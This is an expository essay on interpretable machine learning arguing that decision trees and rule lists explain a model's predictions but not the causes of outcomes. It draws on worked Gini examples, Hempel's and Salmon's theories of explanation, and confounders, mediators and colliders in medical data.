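# Why Rule Lists and Decision Trees Are Mistaken for Explanations

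## How rules and trees are learned, and what an explanation is

Rule lists and decision trees are statistical models that sort cases into groups and attach a prediction to each group. Researchers have built them to estimate stroke risk, predict deaths in intensive care and, more contentiously, forecast whether a defendant will reoffend. They appeal mainly because a person can read the whole model. Watson notes in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Genomics* (2021) that one list for stroke risk fits on an index card.

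A procedure that counts cases produces lines such as "if the patient uses insulin, then the risk of kidney disease is 30%." Readers easily take this as the reason the patient is at risk. But "explanation" can mean at least two different things that a reader might want from such a line.

### Rules, lists and trees

A rule is an if-then statement. Its "if" part, the antecedent, lists feature values, and its "then" part gives a prediction or a probability. A rule list puts several rules in a fixed order and applies the first one whose conditions hold, or a default at the end if none do.

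CORELS's *Rule Lists*, a tutorial page for a rule-learning program of that name, has a toy example. If a person is over 25, predict that she does not like sports. Otherwise, if she lives in the eastern United States, predict the same. Otherwise, if she wears glasses, predict the same again. Otherwise predict that she does like sports. A 24-year-old from the western states who wears glasses gets past the first two rules and stops at the third, so the prediction is that she does not like sports. (The tutorial gives the opposite answer for her, apparently because its writer forgot about the glasses. It is easy to lose track of an "else".)

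The meaning of each rule depends on its place in the list. Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017) say in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* that a rule "captures" a case only if it is the first rule in the list that applies. The third rule above therefore covers only people of 25 or under, outside the eastern states, who wear glasses. Taken out of the list, it would be a different rule, one that applies to everyone who wears glasses.

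A decision tree tests a feature of each case and sends the case down one of two branches according to the result. It continues testing until the case reaches a leaf, a term for both the end point and the group of cases that arrive there. The prediction is the most common outcome in the leaf, or the share of its cases with the outcome being predicted. Every case follows exactly one path, so the leaves form a partition, which means they divide the cases into groups that do not overlap and together cover every case. A rule list also produces a partition.

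A rule list is a decision tree in which each test has at most one branch leading to another test. In the sports example, the first test is whether the person is over 25. "Yes" leads to a leaf and "no" leads to the next test, and this pattern repeats down the list. *Falling Trees* (Babbar, Boner and colleagues, 2026) defines a tree's "branching cost" as the number of tests where both branches lead to further tests, so any tree with a branching cost of zero is a rule list.

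A tree can also be converted to a list, though the rules get longer. Suppose a tree first tests for insulin use, then tests the age of insulin users and the blood pressure of everyone else. It has four leaves and a branching cost of one. It is equivalent to this list: if insulin and over 60, predict the first leaf's value; else if insulin, the second; else if high blood pressure, the third; else the fourth. Since every tree has an equivalent list and every list is a tree, an argument about what one can explain applies to the other.

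### One split, worked by hand

The usual algorithm for learning a tree is greedy, meaning that it makes the best split available at each step and never reconsiders it. CART, which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984, works this way, and so does its long-standing rival C4.5. *Optimal or Greedy Decision Trees?* (van der Linden, Vos and colleagues, 2024) describes the procedure. The algorithm starts with all the training cases. If they share the same outcome, or the tree has reached its size limit, it stops and makes a leaf. Otherwise it tries every feature and every cut-off, keeps the split with the best score, and repeats the process inside each of the two groups.

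The score measures how mixed the outcomes are within each group. Gini impurity is the most popular measure, according to *CART-ELC* (2025). If an outcome occurs in a share p of a group, the group's Gini impurity is 2p(1 − p). This is the chance that two random draws from the group, with the first case put back before the second draw, have different outcomes. It is 0 when everyone in the group has the same outcome and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when the group is evenly divided. The score for a split is the average of the two groups' impurities, weighted by the number of cases in each, and a lower score is better.

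In a hypothetical table of 1,000 patients, 100 have kidney disease. The table's columns include whether each patient uses insulin and whether they are in the older or younger half of the group.

| Group | Patients | With kidney disease | Share (p) | Gini impurity 2p(1 − p) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 0.180 |
| Insulin users | 160 | 48 | 30% | 0.420 |
| Everyone else | 840 | 52 | 6.2% | 0.116 |
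| Older half | 500 | 60 | 12% | 0.211 |
| Younger half | 500 | 40 | 8% | 0.147 |

Before any split, the impurity is 0.180. Splitting on insulin gives 0.16 × 0.420 + 0.84 × 0.116, or about 0.165. Splitting on age gives 0.5 × 0.211 + 0.5 × 0.147, or about 0.179. Insulin lowers the impurity by roughly nineteen times as much as age does, so the algorithm picks insulin. If it stops there, the tree has two leaves, with 30% for insulin users and 6.2% for everyone else.

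The procedure uses only counts, with no information about causes. It would choose the same split if the insulin column were renamed "feature 17". It can also predict insulin use from kidney disease in the same 1,000 patients. Kidney disease is then a good feature to split on, because 48 of the 100 patients who have it use insulin, compared with 112 of the 900 others, and the split lowers the impurity from 0.269 to 0.246. These two results don't show that insulin and kidney disease cause each other. Clouds and rain predict each other, as Watson points out, but the causation runs only from clouds to rain. The invented table follows an example from Carriero, de Hond and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI in Healthcare*, who simulated data in which diabetes caused both the insulin use and the kidney disease but was missing from the model.

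### Greedy trees and optimal lists

Greedy search can miss a better model, because the split that scores best now may leave only poor splits for later. Optimal methods compare whole models instead. Angelino and colleagues' CORELS program starts from a set of candidate rules and searches for the list with the lowest score, defined as training error plus a penalty for length. It abandons an unfinished list once a mathematical bound shows that no completion of it could beat the best list so far. When the search ends, the user has proof that no list built from those rules has a lower score.

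The main benefit of optimal search is compactness. On 109 datasets, van der Linden and colleagues found optimal trees 1.3 to 1.7 percentage points more accurate than greedy ones with the same depth limit of three to five levels. Greedy trees without a depth limit were as accurate as the optimal ones but about five times larger. Greedy results are often optimal or close to it, according to *What Do Differentiable Rule Learners Need?* (2026).

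The certificate covers only error and length. The insulin table shows how little these have to do with kidney disease. Most insulin users in the table don't have kidney disease, so a model that must answer yes or no will answer "no kidney disease" in both leaves. It makes 100 errors with or without the split. CART accepts the split because any separation of high-risk from low-risk patients lowers Gini impurity. A method that minimises errors and penalises length would reject a lone insulin rule. For the same patients and the same disease, whether insulin appears in the model can therefore depend on how the analyst chose to score models.

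### Three aims of a statistical model

In *To Explain or to Predict?*, Shmueli (2010) distinguishes three aims of statistical modelling. Descriptive modelling summarises data compactly. Predictive modelling produces outputs for new observations. Explanatory modelling starts from a theory that one thing causes another and uses the model to test that theory against data.

The insulin tree serves the first aim well. Among these 1,000 patients, 30% of insulin users and 6.2% of the rest had kidney disease. A statement like this, which gives the frequency of an outcome in a group without explaining it, is a statistical descriptor. The tree may also serve the second aim. It assigns a 30% risk to a new patient who uses insulin, which is sensible if she comes from a population like the one in the table. The tree does not serve the third aim, because nobody began with a hypothesis about what insulin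 does to kidneys.

Shmueli gives a mathematical reason to doubt that a model which predicts well must have the causes at least roughly right. The expected error of a prediction has three parts: noise that no model can remove, the squared bias that comes from using the wrong form of model, and the variance that comes from estimating the model on limited data. Someone who wants to explain tries to make the bias small, while someone who wants to predict tries to make the total error small and will accept a wrong model if its variance is low enough. Shmueli shows that the wrong model sometimes predicts better than the correct one.

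A decision tree can also predict perfectly while containing splits that match nothing in the process that generated the data. In one experiment, van der Linden and colleagues generated artificial data from a known tree with eight leaves. With enough training cases, CART predicted every new case correctly, but its trees had 11 leaves.

Shmueli observes that social scientists who test causal theories nearly always use models of association on observational data, and justify this by saying that the theory provides the causality. So the form of a model does not settle which aim it serves, and a tree could in principle help test a causal theory if someone supplied the theory. But the order of work matters. Shmueli's explanatory modeller starts with a hypothesis and then chooses what to measure, whereas a tree-learning algorithm starts with the columns of data, searches all of them, and selects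 whichever one separates the outcomes best.

Other fields have arrived at much the same division. Miguel Hernán and two colleagues, in *Data science is science's second chance to get causal inference right* (2018), list description, prediction and "counterfactual prediction", meaning the prediction of features of the world as it would be if something about it had been different. This version makes the third aim more concrete, since the task is to predict what an intervention (a change made to one factor from outside) would do.

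In practice researchers mix these aims, and they did so long before anyone worried about interpretable AI. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur (2023), in *On the uses and abuses of regression models*, revisit papers that Carlin worked on early in his career. One was a search for "risk factors" for asthma among 8,585 Tasmanian schoolchildren. An automatic procedure selected which factors to keep in the model, and the paper listed them in a table with a measure of association for each. Carlin and Moreno-Betancur now complain that it is rarely clear what the factors in such a table are "important" for. The procedure does not identify good targets for intervention, and it is not a careful way to build a predictor either. It is also worth asking what the features kept in a learned tree are important for.

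### Explaining the prediction and explaining the outcome

Someone who looks at the insulin tree and asks for an explanation might want to know how the model reached its output for a case (an explanation of the prediction) or why the predicted event happens in the world (an explanation of the outcome).

Watson makes this distinction between "model-level" and "system-level" explanation using an imaginary patient, Alice. An algorithm unexpectedly assigns her to a particular subtype of breast cancer, and she wants to know why. A model-level explanation would tell her which of her data led to that result, and it can be correct even if the algorithm is wrong about her. A system-level explanation would tell her what biological conditions produced her disease. It requires the diagnosis to be at least roughly right, and it also needs assumptions about how the variables depend on one another. Watson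 warns that these assumptions may be difficult or even impossible to test.

A small tree gives about as good an explanation of its prediction as anyone could want, because every part of the model's working can be stated. The model gave this patient a risk of 30% because she uses insulin, and 48 of the 160 insulin users in the training table were ill. Nothing else affected the output. The tree splits on insulin because that split scored 0.165, lower than the 0.179 for the split on age. Changing "yes" to "no" in the insulin column would reduce the predicted risk to 6.2%.

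The same tree does not explain the outcome. It does not describe how kidneys fail or estimate what would happen to this patient if she stopped taking insulin. The 6.2% comes from changing an entry in a table, which is different from changing her treatment.

The claim of completeness holds only if the tree is small. In the experiments of van der Linden and colleagues, greedy trees without a depth limit grew to tens of thousands of nodes on the largest datasets. A reader could follow a single case through such a tree but could not understand the model as a whole. But making a model small enough to read does not turn its associations into causes. Carriero and colleagues used a complex model for their kidney example, and pointed out that the conclusion holds equally for models that are transparent by design, including simple decision trees.

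Freiesleben, Molnar and colleagues (2022) write in *Scientific Inference With Interpretable Machine Learning* that scientists often slide from one kind of explanation to the other. A property they describe in many traditional scientific models helps to explain why. Every part of such a model stands for some part of the phenomenon, so a scientist can read facts about the world directly off the model. In their example, a line predicts students' mathematics grades from their Portuguese grades, and its slope, 0.77, stands for the strength of the association between the two. A tree is partly like this, because its tests carry familiar names like "insulin" or "age", whereas a neural network has only anonymous weights. The 30% in the leaf also stands for something real, but like the 0.77 it stands for an association, and Freiesleben and colleagues hold that interpreting a model yields only associations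 unless one adds further assumptions.

The people who build these models know the difference between explaining a prediction and explaining the outcome itself. Angelino and colleagues write that rule lists are interpretable because "the rules provide a reason for each prediction". Later in the same paper, they warn that their models "cannot be used for policy-making because they are not causal models". The two remarks are consistent because the first is only about why the model makes each prediction.

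In *Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics*, Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler (2026) distinguish the structure of a model from its scientific content, meaning how far it can be mapped onto what a field already knows. They allow that shallow decision trees may have both, like Newtonian gravity. That seems fair for a tree whose features an expert already understands. But by their own account, connecting a model to causal mechanisms takes more than its structure. A kidney specialist who reads the insulin split and immediately thinks of diabetes makes that connection using her own knowledge, which is not in the table.

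## The philosophical argument: is a partition ever an explanation?

Philosophers of science have long asked whether an explanation needs causal knowledge, like the kidney specialist's. One influential answer was that a partition with the right probabilities is enough, though its author later gave up this view.

### Explanation as argument

The modern debate starts from the deductive-nomological model, which Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim published in 1948. In this model, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* describes it, an explanation is a valid argument with true premises. The conclusion describes the event, and at least one premise is a law of nature that the argument needs. For example, this crystal turned the flame yellow because it is a sodium salt, and all sodium salts turn a flame yellow. Hempel later added a version for laws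 that hold only most of the time, in which the premises must make the event highly probable. In his example, John Jones recovered quickly from a strep infection because he took penicillin, and almost all such infections clear up quickly after penicillin.

In both versions, explaining an event means showing that one should have expected it. Hempel wanted to say this without taking the idea of a cause for granted, because he thought that idea needed its own analysis.

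Learned rules fit Hempel's model of explanation. The rule is the general premise, the features of the case are the particular premise, and the prediction follows from them. Anyone who reads a learned rule as a reason is applying something like this model.

However, the model counts some arguments as explanations when they are not. Given the height of a flagpole, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, one can deduce the length of the shadow. With the sun at 45 degrees, a ten-metre pole casts a ten-metre shadow. One can just as validly deduce the height of the pole from the length of the shadow, but nobody thinks the pole is ten metres tall because of its shadow.

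Wesley Salmon gave another counterexample in *Statistical Explanation* (1971). John Jones has regularly taken his wife's birth control pills. Every man who regularly takes birth control pills avoids pregnancy. Therefore John Jones has avoided pregnancy. The premises are true and the conclusion follows, but the pills had no effect on whether he became pregnant.

The flagpole argument goes in the wrong direction, from effect to cause, and the pill argument includes an irrelevant fact. Learned rules can have either fault. The insulin table has the first, since it predicts insulin use from kidney disease as readily as the reverse.

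### Salmon's statistical relevance model

Salmon concluded that an explanation is not an argument at all. It is a collection of the factors that make a difference to the probability of the event. Within a population A, he called a property C statistically relevant to an outcome B if and only if

P(B | A, C) ≠ P(B | A).

C is relevant to an outcome within A if the outcome is more common or less common among members of A that have C than in A as a whole. Among men, the probability of pregnancy is zero with or without birth control pills, so the pills are irrelevant and are left out of the explanation, though they are relevant among women.

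A group is homogeneous for an outcome if no property, measured or unmeasured, divides it into parts where the outcome has different probabilities. Salmon excluded properties that one can apply only after learning the outcome, because "patients who got well within a week" would divide any group of patients perfectly. A homogeneous partition divides a group A into cells C₁ to Cₙ so that every cell is homogeneous for the outcome B and no two cells have the same probability of B.

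To explain why some member x of A has the outcome B, one must give three things:

1. the probability of B in the whole population, P(B | A);
2. a homogeneous partition of A, with the probability of B in each cell, P(B | A, Cᵢ);
3. the cell that x belongs to.

The encyclopedia illustrates this with strep and penicillin. Suppose that only two things affect whether a patient recovers quickly: whether she takes penicillin, and whether her strain of the bacterium resists it. The drug helps only against a non-resistant strain. With invented numbers for 1,000 patients, the tree looks like this:

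```
All strep patients (1,000): 65% recover quickly
|
+-- No penicillin (400): 40%
|
+-- Penicillin (600)
    |
    +-- Resistant strain (100): 40%
    |
    +-- Non-resistant strain (500): 90%
```

The tree has three leaves, but the homogeneous partition has only two cells because it merges the two leaves at 40%. A tree that splits on one feature at a time needs the extra leaf, while a rule list can avoid it with "if penicillin and non-resistant strain, then 90%; else 40%."

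Suppose Jones took penicillin for a non-resistant strain and recovered quickly. The explanation is that 65% of strep patients recover quickly, that the rate is 90% in one cell and 40% in the other, and that Jones is in the 90% cell. Another patient in that cell may still be ill after two weeks, and the same information explains her case. Salmon accepted this result, though many people find it odd. Improbable outcomes sometimes occur, and if a cell really is homogeneous, no further fact distinguishes the patients who recover quickly from those who don't.

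He also pointed to paresis, a late complication of syphilis. Only people with untreated latent syphilis develop it, and few of them do, yet doctors rightly cite the syphilis to explain it. A leaf with a 30% probability is therefore no worse an explanation than one with a 90% probability. Under Hempel's statistical version, the 30% could not explain why an insulin user has kidney disease, because the probability is too low.

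Salmon's arithmetic also resembles that of decision trees. He measured how far a population is from homogeneous by taking the variance of the cell probabilities across its members and multiplying by four. For the strep patients this comes to 0.25. The partition lowers the same patients' Gini impurity by 0.125, from 0.455 to 0.330. Salmon's measure is always twice the drop in Gini impurity. So when CART, published thirteen years later, picks the split that lowers impurity most, it also picks the split that scores highest on Salmon's measure.

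On Salmon's 1971 model, a perfect tree would be an explanation once someone merged any leaves with equal probabilities. Whoever had such a partition would know every relevant factor and the correct odds for every case, and Salmon wrote, "What more could one ask of an explanation?"

### How real trees fall short of the 1971 standard

Many real trees are not perfect in this sense, because they stop growing while a feature in the table could still split a leaf into groups with different chances. If an analyst allows the strep tree only one question, the penicillin leaf contains 600 patients, of whom 490, or about 82%, recover quickly. That figure is too low for the 500 patients whose chance is 90% and far too high for the 100 whose chance is 40%.

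There are good reasons to stop splitting a tree early, since long trees are hard to read and small leaves give unreliable frequencies. Salmon discussed the conflict between narrowness and reliability in the work of Hans Reichenbach, who had recommended referring an event to the narrowest class with reliable statistics. Still, Salmon thought it a serious error to leave a group undivided when one knows how to divide it and can do so. Someone who cuts a tree to three levels to make it readable can easily make that error.

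If the table had no column for the strain, the tree could have the same 82% leaf, and growing it further would not help. Salmon called such a group "epistemically homogeneous", meaning that people know or suspect that something divides it but do not know what. His example was strep infections that do or do not respond to penicillin. His definition requires actual homogeneity, although he allowed philosophers who found this too strict to substitute the epistemic kind.

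Another difficulty is that Salmon's probabilities are long-run frequencies, whereas a leaf reports a count from a sample. In the insulin table, 48 of 160 insulin users have kidney disease, and with so few patients a 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 23% to 37%. Salmon's definition of homogeneity also requires exact equality, but two halves of a leaf will rarely show exactly the same frequency, even if the feature dividing them is pure noise. Even when a finite table reveals no difference within a leaf, it cannot establish that the leaf is homogeneous.

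A sudden drop in a barometer reading makes a storm more probable, so on Salmon's model it seems to explain the storm. He conceded that such "symptomatic" explanations have real value as long as nobody knows that they only cite symptoms. On this view, the insulin tree might explain kidney disease for a reader who knew nothing except the table. But someone should nearly always suspect a symptom in hospital data, and Salmon added that once people suspect one, they look hard for the cause.

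### Why the statistics were not enough

Salmon's method for removing symptoms was "screening off", an idea he borrowed from Reichenbach. A property D screens off C from the outcome B when

P(B | A, C, D) = P(B | A, D) ≠ P(B | A, C).

Once we know that atmospheric pressure has dropped across the region, the barometer reading adds nothing to the forecast. The pressure screens off the reading, but not vice versa, so the explanation should cite the pressure. This reasoning uses only probabilities, not facts about causes.

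It did not quite give him the direction of causation, though. In one example, two actors eat a spoiled meal and fall ill, and the theatre cancels the show. The cancellation does not explain the illness. But even someone who knows about the meal will think the illness more likely on hearing of the cancellation, so the meal does not screen the cancellation off. "At this point experiment must be admitted," Salmon wrote. He imagined a theatre that cancels shows or stages them with substitutes, regardless of anyone's health. Under those conditions, learning of the cancellation does not change the probability that the actors are ill. He treated the flagpole similarly, using mirrors and extra lights to remove the shadow while leaving the pole in place. These probabilities come from an experiment and are not in a table of past performances.

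Near the end of the essay, Salmon wrote that he would have "serious misgivings" about his model if nobody could analyse causation in purely statistical terms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy now treats it as settled that nobody can. Its example compares a common cause, where B produces both A and C, with a chain, where A produces B and B produces C. The relevance relations are the same in both, because A and C are correlated and B screens each off from the other.

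The barometer shows why. If the pressure drives both the reading and the storm, the probability of any combination of the three is

P(pressure) × P(reading | pressure) × P(storm | pressure).

In an imaginary world where the barometer controls the pressure and the pressure causes the storm, it is

P(reading) × P(pressure | reading) × P(storm | pressure).

The first two terms in each line multiply to the probability of that pressure and that reading occurring together. So the two worlds can produce exactly the same tables, and a learning algorithm would grow the same tree in both. But pushing the needle down would bring on storms in the imaginary world and not in the real one. People know which world they live in from physics and handling barometers.

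This objection is much more serious than the complaints about early stopping, missing columns and small samples, which apply only to imperfect trees. Even with unlimited data and perfectly homogeneous leaves, the tree would be the same in both worlds.

### What mechanisms and interventions add

By 1984 Salmon had stopped trying to define explanation in statistical terms. In his new account, the causal-mechanical model, an explanation describes the physical processes that lead up to an event and the interactions between them. A causal process can carry a mark, as a baseball carries a scuff. A moving shadow is not a causal process, because a change to its edge disappears unless someone keeps making it. Two processes interact when they meet and both are changed afterward, as when two cars collide and dent each other.

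Salmon kept the partition. *The Causal Mechanical Model of Explanation*, Woodward's review of Salmon's 1984 book, describes the new view of explanation as a "two-stage affair". First one collects the statistical relevance relations, much as before. Then one gives a causal account of why they hold. The relations are evidence for the causal claims, and only the causal claims explain. A learned tree seems to belong in the first stage. A researcher can learn from it that insulin users have more kidney disease, a fact that needs explaining and is perhaps a clue to its own explanation.

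*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still uses this distinction. It defines mechanistic interpretability, the study of what happens inside neural networks, partly by its search for causal processes rather than statistical correlations.

Tracing processes also has limits. As Woodward pointed out, nobody explains the behaviour of a gas by following each molecule, and saying only that the molecules collide according to Newton's laws explains almost nothing. A good explanation of a gas leaves out most of the causal detail.

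Woodward's own account, which philosophers call interventionist, does not require the detail. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, gives its three conditions. A model M explains why Y has the value y by citing the fact that X has the value x if:

1. M's general claims are at least roughly accurate, and X and Y really do have those values;
2. according to M, Y would equal y under an intervention that set X to x;
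3. some possible intervention would set X to a different value, and M correctly describes the different value that Y would then take.

The insulin tree meets the first condition if read as a set of frequencies, but it cannot meet the other two, which concern the effect of changing a patient's treatment. The strep tree seems to do better only because its readers already believe that penicillin kills the bacteria.

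Watson notes that the same three conditions are easy to meet when Y is a model's output. A doctor can lower the heart rate in a copy of a patient's data and see whether the model's diagnosis changes. If the algorithm is fixed, deterministic and open to queries, the usual obstacles to causal inference disappear. It will behave tomorrow as it does today, hidden common causes cannot interfere, and running it again with altered data shows what would have happened. None of this holds for the patient's body. Her heart rate may only correlate with some unmeasured mechanism, and the altered copy may describe a patient who could not exist.

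In *Axe the X in XAI*, Páez rejects causal talk about models. He argues that a neural network's calculation is mathematical, so nothing in it transmits a mark in Salmon's sense, and talk of causes is only an analogy. This is a fair objection to the causal-mechanical model, but a weaker one against Watson, who relies on Woodward's conditions, which require only that the output would change if someone changed the input. Páez himself grants that an approach of this kind at least does not depend on physical mechanisms.

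### The dispute over machine learning

Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020) argue in *What is Interpretability?* that four established philosophical accounts of explanation apply to neural networks, including Hempel's two accounts and Salmon's causal-mechanical account. They hold that added complexity can make an explanation harder to understand without making it any less an explanation.

One of their examples is an 18-layer network that classifies mammograms by breast tissue density. Its classification of an image can be deduced from the numbers that encode the image, all the network's weights, and the rule that the most probable class is chosen. If that deduction counts as an explanation, so does a patient's path through a small decision tree.

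Páez replies that a trained model is not a law. Hempel insisted that laws are not "conveniently telescoped summaries of finite sets of data", and Páez thinks that a list of learned weights is such a summary. The phrase fits a leaf even better, since "48 of 160" summarizes a finite set. Erasmus and colleagues could best answer that the finished model covers every possible input, including patients not yet born. Páez partly concedes this when he likens models to laws of nature in that both admit infinitely many inputs. Some of his other objections concern the hidden layers of deep networks, so they do not apply to a tree that anyone can read.

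Even if Erasmus and colleagues are right, their deduction explains only the prediction, not why the woman has dense tissue. Their one example about the world is that a mutated BRCA1 gene raises the probability of breast cancer, so the mutation explains why a patient with it has the disease. This argument has the same form as a leaf in a decision tree. It is convincing because there is independent medical evidence that the mutation contributes to cancer. An argument from a symptom would have the same form, but the symptom wouldn't explain the disease. They also accept that irrelevant premises make a deductive explanation worse but don't stop it from being an explanation. By that standard, the pills do explain why John Jones is not pregnant, only badly. A learned rule can be called an explanation on these terms, but this tells us very little about the rule.

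Durán takes nearly the opposite view in *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021), an article about medicine. He objects to a long-standing habit of interpreting classifications as explanations. He holds that a genuine scientific explanation has a part that explains, a thing to be explained and an explanatory relation between them.

The best reply to Durán uses Salmon's 1971 model, in which explaining a case consists of placing it in the right cell of the right partition. On this model, classification and explanation are not different in kind. Durán says he is neutral between theories of explanation, so he cannot simply dismiss this one. But the reply works only for a perfect tree, and it rests on a theory that Salmon himself abandoned. Durán's separation of classification from explanation seems right for the trees that people actually build.

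*Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) proposes treating the whole field as a branch of statistics. This suits a leaf well, since a careful statistician would report its percentage with a sample size, a margin of error and a description of the population. But statisticians also run randomised trials to find out what causes what. If a trial had assigned penicillin at random, the first split of the strep tree would estimate the drug's effect. So even if a leaf is a statistic, we still have to ask how the data were produced before deciding whether it helps to explain anything.

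In *Explaining Explanations in AI*, Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter (2019) compare surrogate models, which are simple models such as trees that imitate a more complex one, to the approximate models that scientists use. Newtonian physics is accurate enough for most engineering but fails at very large and very small scales, and an engineer who knows this can use it safely. A lay person who receives a surrogate tree as "the explanation" usually doesn't know where it stops being accurate, so it may mislead her. They suggest it would be more useful to tell her how her data would have had to differ for the decision to change.

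One objection is that approximate models often do explain things. We accept a Newtonian account of why a bridge fell, even though relativity is more exact. Páez argues along these lines that a surrogate need only be "true enough", which he judges by whether people can use it, for example to work out correctly what would happen if an input were different. Mittelstadt and colleagues could accept much of this, since they agree that a surrogate with well-understood limits can answer "what if" questions. But those answers are about the complex model, so a tree that imitates a risk model perfectly may still not explain why anyone is ill.

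## What a split can and cannot say about causes

The insulin table is ambiguous in the same way as the barometer readings. Among 160 insulin users, 48 were ill, compared with 52 of the other 840 patients. These counts could arise whether insulin damages the kidneys or has no effect on them.

### One table, several worlds

Suppose first that diabetes damages the kidneys and insulin has no effect on them, but the hospital did not record who has diabetes. Of the 1,000 patients, 200 are diabetic, and 160 of those take insulin. No other patients do. Kidney disease affects 30% of diabetics and 5% of everyone else, so 48 of the 160 insulin users have it. Among the other 840 patients, 52 have it (12 of the 40 diabetics and 40 of the 800 people without diabetes).

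Now suppose that insulin itself causes the disease, raising a person's risk from 6.2% to 30%, and that the people who take it are otherwise just like the people who don't. Again, 48 of the 160 users and 52 of the non-users are ill.

| | Diabetes world | Insulin world |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin users who are ill | 48 of 160 | 48 of 160 |
| Other patients who are ill | 52 of 840 | 52 of 840 |
| Total ill if nobody had taken insulin | 100 | about 62 |

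The recorded data are identical in both worlds, so the algorithm grows the same tree. But if nobody had taken insulin, the same 100 people would be ill in the diabetes world, while in the insulin world only about 10 of the 160 users would be ill instead of 48.

We cannot even tell from the tree whether insulin harms or helps. Suppose insulin cuts diabetics' risk from 40% to 30%, and 4.5% of people without diabetes are ill. Then 48 of the 160 insulin users are ill, as before, and so are 52 of the 840 non-users (16 of the 40 untreated diabetics and 36 of the 800 people without diabetes). This third world therefore yields the same rule as the other two, "if insulin, then 30%", but here withholding insulin would raise the total number of ill people from 100 to 116.

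Checking how closely the rule fits the model would not help. *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity* (Chen, Liang and colleagues, 2026) scores a region of inputs by multiplying the share of inputs inside it for which the model gives a certain output by the share of inputs outside it for which the model does not. If the region is "takes insulin" and the output is "risk above 20%", the insulin tree gets the maximum score of 1 in all of these worlds. This is not a fault in the method, because the paper says it studies a trained model and not real-world mechanisms. But a reader who sees "causal" in the title could easily miss that limit.

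A column for diabetes would help. In the diabetes world, splitting on diabetes gives a Gini impurity of 0.160, slightly lower than the 0.165 for insulin, so the algorithm would choose diabetes. Among diabetics, 30% are ill whether or not they take insulin, so a second split on insulin would not reduce impurity, and the tree would no longer include insulin. In the insulin world, insulin would stay in the tree if diabetes leads to insulin use but is harmless in itself. Recording more columns does not always help, however, because some hide real causes, and some misleading associations come from the choice of patients.

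### Confounders, mediators and colliders

Carriero and colleagues built their simulation to show three ways in which a model can predict well and mislead about causes. They wrote down these causal relations and generated data from them:

```
smoking  --> hypertension --> kidney disease
diabetes --> kidney disease
diabetes --> insulin
age      --> kidney disease
age            --> admission to hospital
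kidney disease --> admission to hospital
```

Every arrow stands for an increase, so being older makes both kidney disease and a hospital stay more likely. The model diagnosed kidney disease among patients already in hospital, using only smoking, hypertension, age and insulin. It learned from 20,000 simulated cases. On 100,000 new ones it had an AUROC of 0.80, meaning that 80% of the time it gave a randomly chosen patient with kidney disease a higher risk than a randomly chosen patient without it. Its predicted risks were also well calibrated.

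The model was XGBoost, which adds up the outputs of many small trees and is too complex to read directly. Carriero and colleagues therefore used SHAP, a method that takes the gap between a patient's prediction and the average prediction and divides it among the features. They compared the results with the diagram.

Insulin had the strongest association with the outcome, although the causal diagram has no arrow from insulin to kidney disease. The two are associated because diabetes is a confounder, a common cause of both. Smoking contributed least, although it does cause the disease. Its effect passes entirely through hypertension, a mediator, so smoking status adds little to the prediction once the model includes blood pressure. The model predicted lower risks for older patients, which is the wrong direction. Hospital admission is a collider, a common effect of age and kidney disease, and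 selecting people by a common effect can create or reverse an association between its causes.

Carriero and colleagues claim that the lesson extends to transparent models, but they did not fit one to support this. A few small trees worked by hand can test the claim. The two-leaf insulin tree already covers the case of a confounder.

Suppose hypertension mediates the effect of smoking on kidney disease in a group of 400 smokers and 600 non-smokers. Hypertension affects 60% of the smokers and 20% of the non-smokers. Kidney disease affects 20% of people with hypertension and 5% of people without it, whether or not they smoke. So 14% of smokers and 8% of non-smokers have kidney disease, a total of 104 people. Splitting on hypertension gives an impurity of 0.176 and splitting on smoking gives 0.185, so the algorithm picks hypertension. Within each resulting leaf, smokers and non-smokers have the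 same risk, so the tree never splits on smoking. But if none of these people had ever smoked, 80 would have kidney disease instead of 104.

To illustrate the collider, imagine 1,000 younger people, 50 of whom have kidney disease, and 1,000 older people, 100 of whom have it. The hospital admits half of the people with kidney disease in each group. Among those without it, the hospital admits 2% of the younger people and 20% of the older people for other complaints.

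| | Ill in the population | Ill among those in hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Younger | 50 of 1,000 (5%) | 25 of 44 (57%) |
| Older | 100 of 1,000 (10%) | 50 of 230 (22%) |

A tree grown on the hospital's records would give younger patients the higher risk. This is correct for patients in that hospital, because the older ones have so many other reasons to be there. But it would be wrong to infer that ageing protects the kidneys, when in fact it harms them.

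So the claim holds up, and in one respect a single tree is worse than the complex model. SHAP still listed smoking, at the bottom, but the small tree leaves it out, and a reader could easily conclude from this that smoking is harmless.

A real advantage of transparent models is that a doctor can read a strange rule and question it, as happened with a rule that gave pneumonia patients with asthma a lower risk of death. But the age split would look just as strange, and a doctor who deleted it would make the model's predictions worse. Carriero and colleagues warn that an unexpected direction doesn't necessarily mean a model works badly. Their simulation can't show how common these distortions are, because they designed it to contain all three.

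### The Table 2 fallacy

Epidemiologists know this problem from regression tables like the one of asthma risk factors among Tasmanian schoolchildren. In a typical medical paper, Table 2 lists how strongly each of several variables is associated with the outcome, adjusted for all the others. *The Table 2 Fallacy* (Westreich and Greenland, 2013) named the mistake of reading every line of that table as the same kind of effect. One paper that Westreich and Greenland criticised, on workplace violence and psychiatric drug use, listed results for gender, age, education and income beside those for violence without indicating that they might need different interpretations.

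Their own example is a study of whether HIV infection raises the risk of stroke. Older people and smokers are more likely to have HIV in this example, and age and smoking also affect stroke directly, so the analyst adjusts for both:

log-odds of stroke = β₀ + β₁ × HIV + β₂ × smoking + β₃ × age

If the assumed diagram is right, β₁ is the total effect of HIV at a given age and level of smoking. But β₂ is only part of the effect of smoking, because smoking raises the risk of stroke partly by making HIV infection more likely, and holding HIV fixed removes that part. The coefficient for age leaves out even more of age's effect, because the model also holds smoking fixed, and in this example smoking depends on age.

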